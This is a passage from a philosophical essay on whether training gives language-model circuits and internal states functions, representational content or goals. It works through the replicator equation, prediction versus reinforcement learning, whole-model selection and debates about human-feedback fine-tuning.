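dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(dsᵢ/dt − Σⱼ pⱼ dsⱼ/dt) = pᵢ(rᵢ − average reward)

The average weights each reward by the probability of its action. This is the replicator equation. *Pruning as Evolution* added it to training as a separate step, but here it follows from how the scores change.

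Suppose action A earns a reward of 3 and action B earns 2, and the model starts by choosing A 20 percent of the time. The average reward is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The probability of A therefore rises at a rate of 0.2 × (3 − 2.2) = 0.16, and the probability of B falls at the same rate.

| Time | Probability of A | Probability of B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
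| 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 2.65 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 2.93 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.99 |

Action B always earns a reward, and its score keeps rising. It becomes rare only because A's score rises faster. Without A, the model would choose B every time. The linkage between the two actions is therefore 1. They also share a limited resource, because each time the model chooses A, it loses a chance to choose B.

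Actual training follows the replicator equation less exactly, because the model usually learns only from actions it has tried. A simple version changes each action's score at a rate of pᵢ(rᵢ − average reward), so common actions get larger updates. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 and rewards of 3, 2.5 and 0, which makes the average reward 2.05. The replicator equation would make the second action more likely, but the simple version makes it less likely at first, because the score of the most common action rises much faster. The actions still compete, but being common gives an action an extra advantage.

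On Garson's theory, a behavior that wins such a competition can have a function. If a language model learns to check its arithmetic because answers with fewer mistakes earn more reward, the function of checking is to catch mistakes.

This function is harder to extend to a circuit. In Garson and Papineau's example of the rat that learns to eat red things, each behavior depends on its own synapse, so selecting the behavior also selects the synapse. In an artificial network, checking the arithmetic and not checking it may depend on mostly the same weights. The two behaviors would then compete without any competition between circuits.

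### When training supplies the right answer

Language models first learn by prediction, which involves no trials of this kind. Suppose the training text says that a spider has eight legs, and the model gives "eight" a probability of one in a thousand. Training raises that probability immediately, because the text supplies the right word. With reinforcement learning, the model would need a thousand attempts on average to produce "eight" and earn a reward.

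The possible next words still compete, because their probabilities add up to 1. But the model may never have answered "eight", so the results of giving that answer cannot explain why it now tends to give it. Prediction training therefore doesn't select behaviors by their past effects, as trial and error does.

This does not rule out functions for circuits. A circuit that slightly raised the probability of "eight" already reduced the loss, even though the model had never produced the word. Gradient descent can strengthen the circuit for that reason.

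### Selection of whole models

Developers may train several versions of a model, test them, and release the best one. Many computers then run copies of it. This process includes variation, selection and copying, so the released model might have a function even under the traditional selected-effects theory. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, suggest that the many choices involved in designing an AI system give it a selection history, at least to the degree that other artifacts have one.

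Natural selection gave hearts a function by favoring whole animals, so selecting whole models might give functions to their circuits. But hearts gained their function because animals differed in how well their hearts worked. Suppose a developer compares two models that detect fur equally well and releases the one that detects wheels better. This choice helps explain why the released copies detect wheels well, but not why they can detect fur, because the other model would have detected fur just as well.

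Developers compare far fewer models than there are animals subject to natural selection, and they often judge each model by its overall scores. Most useful circuits may have close equivalents in every candidate model, so selection among models probably gives functions to relatively few circuits.

Buller's theory would assign functions to more circuits. It requires inheritance, and although circuits are not inherited during training, released copies do inherit them from the finished model. Detecting fur may have helped the original model pass its tests, whether or not other models could do it too. The fur detector in a copy could then have a function even if the one in the original did not.

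### Selection histories and the meaning of a model's states

Philosophers have applied theories of function to AI mainly to find out whether a network's internal states and outputs can be about anything. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a network called SmartCredit that gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a credit score of 550. Its designers trained it to match human assessors' scores in millions of old cases. With other training data, the same program might have learned to identify people's political affiliation, so the network's design alone does not make 550 a credit score.

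Cappelen and Dever use the network's causal history to explain how its output can mean "high risk". They propose a function-based account of predication, the act of applying such a label to a particular person.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) compare training with evolution more directly. They argue that training retains arrangements of weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection retains traits that increase fitness. They acknowledge that mutations are random and changes to weights are not, but think this difference is irrelevant because both processes optimize something and so make it possible to distinguish normal from abnormal performance.

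They are right that variation need not be random. Garson says the same about synapses, which can grow in response to activity and then compete. The greater difficulty is that gradient descent normally works with only one arrangement of weights at a time and replaces it at every step, so no arrangement outlasts a rival. Their point about optimization supports a theory like Shea's better than it supports a selected-effects theory.

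Coelho Mollo and Millière recognize this problem. They say language models more clearly undergo something like learning than the right kind of selection, and add that learning alone may be enough on Shea's view. Their own account requires an internal state to carry information about something in the world and to have a history that gives it the function of doing so.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think fine-tuning with human feedback is the clearest case in which models meet the second condition. People rank several of a model's answers to the same prompt, often by how truthful, helpful and harmless the answers are. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model so that its answers rank higher. In a post written after the paper's publication in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that internal states persist through this training if they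 help the model produce true answers.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue, more tentatively, that learning to predict may sometimes be enough to give a model's internal states a function. They discuss a small model that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being told the rules. They report that researchers could work out the contents of each square from the model's internal states with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When the researchers altered these states to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. Keeping track of the board helps the model predict moves, so training may have given these states the function of tracking it.

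#### Truth, word statistics or what people believe?

Three other papers distinguish between prediction and fine-tuning. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains that a supporter of this approach has to show that a model has functions directed at particular things in the world, and that representing those things helps it perform those functions. Predicting words concerns relations between words, so it doesn't obviously provide such functions.

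*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a model trained only on prediction has the function of predicting the next token. Fine-tuning with human feedback can add the function of giving appropriate or true answers, because it penalizes bad answers for what they mean. According to *Are language models rational?* (2024), a model's internal states can become beliefs if fine-tuning selects them for their contribution to truthfulness.

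Two papers from 2026 are more skeptical. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that language models have serious difficulty meeting the requirement of a selection history. It concludes that features learned through prediction represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them toward what people believe instead of the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that a model's selection history gets its connection to the world from human raters. Cojocariu also says that theories based on selection history became credible by explaining animals that were selected for things like feeding and fleeing.

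Sober's test helps clarify the disagreement about human feedback. True answers and answers that raters believe are usually the same, so the test is to consider cases where they differ. If the raters share a false belief, training rewards answers that agree with it. This suggests that training selects for agreement with the raters and favors true answers only because raters often recognize them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a similar problem arises with frogs. A frog will snap at a small dark pellet, yet many philosophers say that its visual system has the function of detecting food. The raters' beliefs would then be a means of reaching the truth, as the dark, moving shape is a means of finding food. The reply is stronger when raters check answers against evidence than when they rely on what they already believe. If a program checks and scores mathematical answers during training,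 raters' beliefs about each answer do not affect the score.

None of these arguments relies on lottery tickets. They concern what training rewards, and would work equally well if random initialization contained no useful subnetworks. But they still face the other difficulties. Even if training selected an internal state, there may or may not have been competing states, and training may have either kept the state because of what it did or built it as needed. These differences matter for an argument based on Garson's theory, but not for one based on Shea's.

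### From function to goal

A heart has the function of pumping blood, but it doesn't have a goal. It doesn't represent circulation as something to achieve, or look for another way to move blood when a valve fails. Similarly, a circuit could have the function of detecting fur without having that as a goal.

The word "goal" sometimes has a weaker meaning. *Are language models rational?* describes truthfulness as a new goal that internal states can acquire through fine-tuning, meaning that truth becomes part of the standard by which the states count as correct or incorrect. A function can provide this standard without giving the model any tendency to pursue the truth.

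Goldstein and Levinstein argue that beliefs and desires require stable dispositions to act as well as internal representations. The Othello model represents the board, but it learned only to predict legal moves, so it has no evident goal of winning. A model with that goal would need to represent winning, or something that leads to it, and choose moves because of their expected results. It should also choose different moves when its opponent blocks the first plan.

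A single fur detector or addition circuit does not represent possible outcomes or choose actions, so a goal would more plausibly belong to a larger system in which different parts help do these things. Each part might have a function in producing the system's behavior without having the goal itself, just as the parts of an animal's eye help it find food without looking for food themselves.

In 2024, Goldstein and Levinstein found that language models' behavior in games suggested plans of action but did not settle whether the models had desires. They thought the answer depended on whether a model's outputs were stable enough to be best explained by a goal. They also noted that much discussion of AI safety assumes AI systems will have goals. Evidence that a network's circuits have functions would not justify this assumption.

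Recent systems often combine a language model with memory and tools, and some act in a computer environment or the physical world. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the representations in such a system belong to the language model, to a part that makes plans, or to the whole system as it operates over time. The same question applies to goals. If a goal depends on the model, memory and tools working together, the training history of any one circuit will explain only part of why the system has it.
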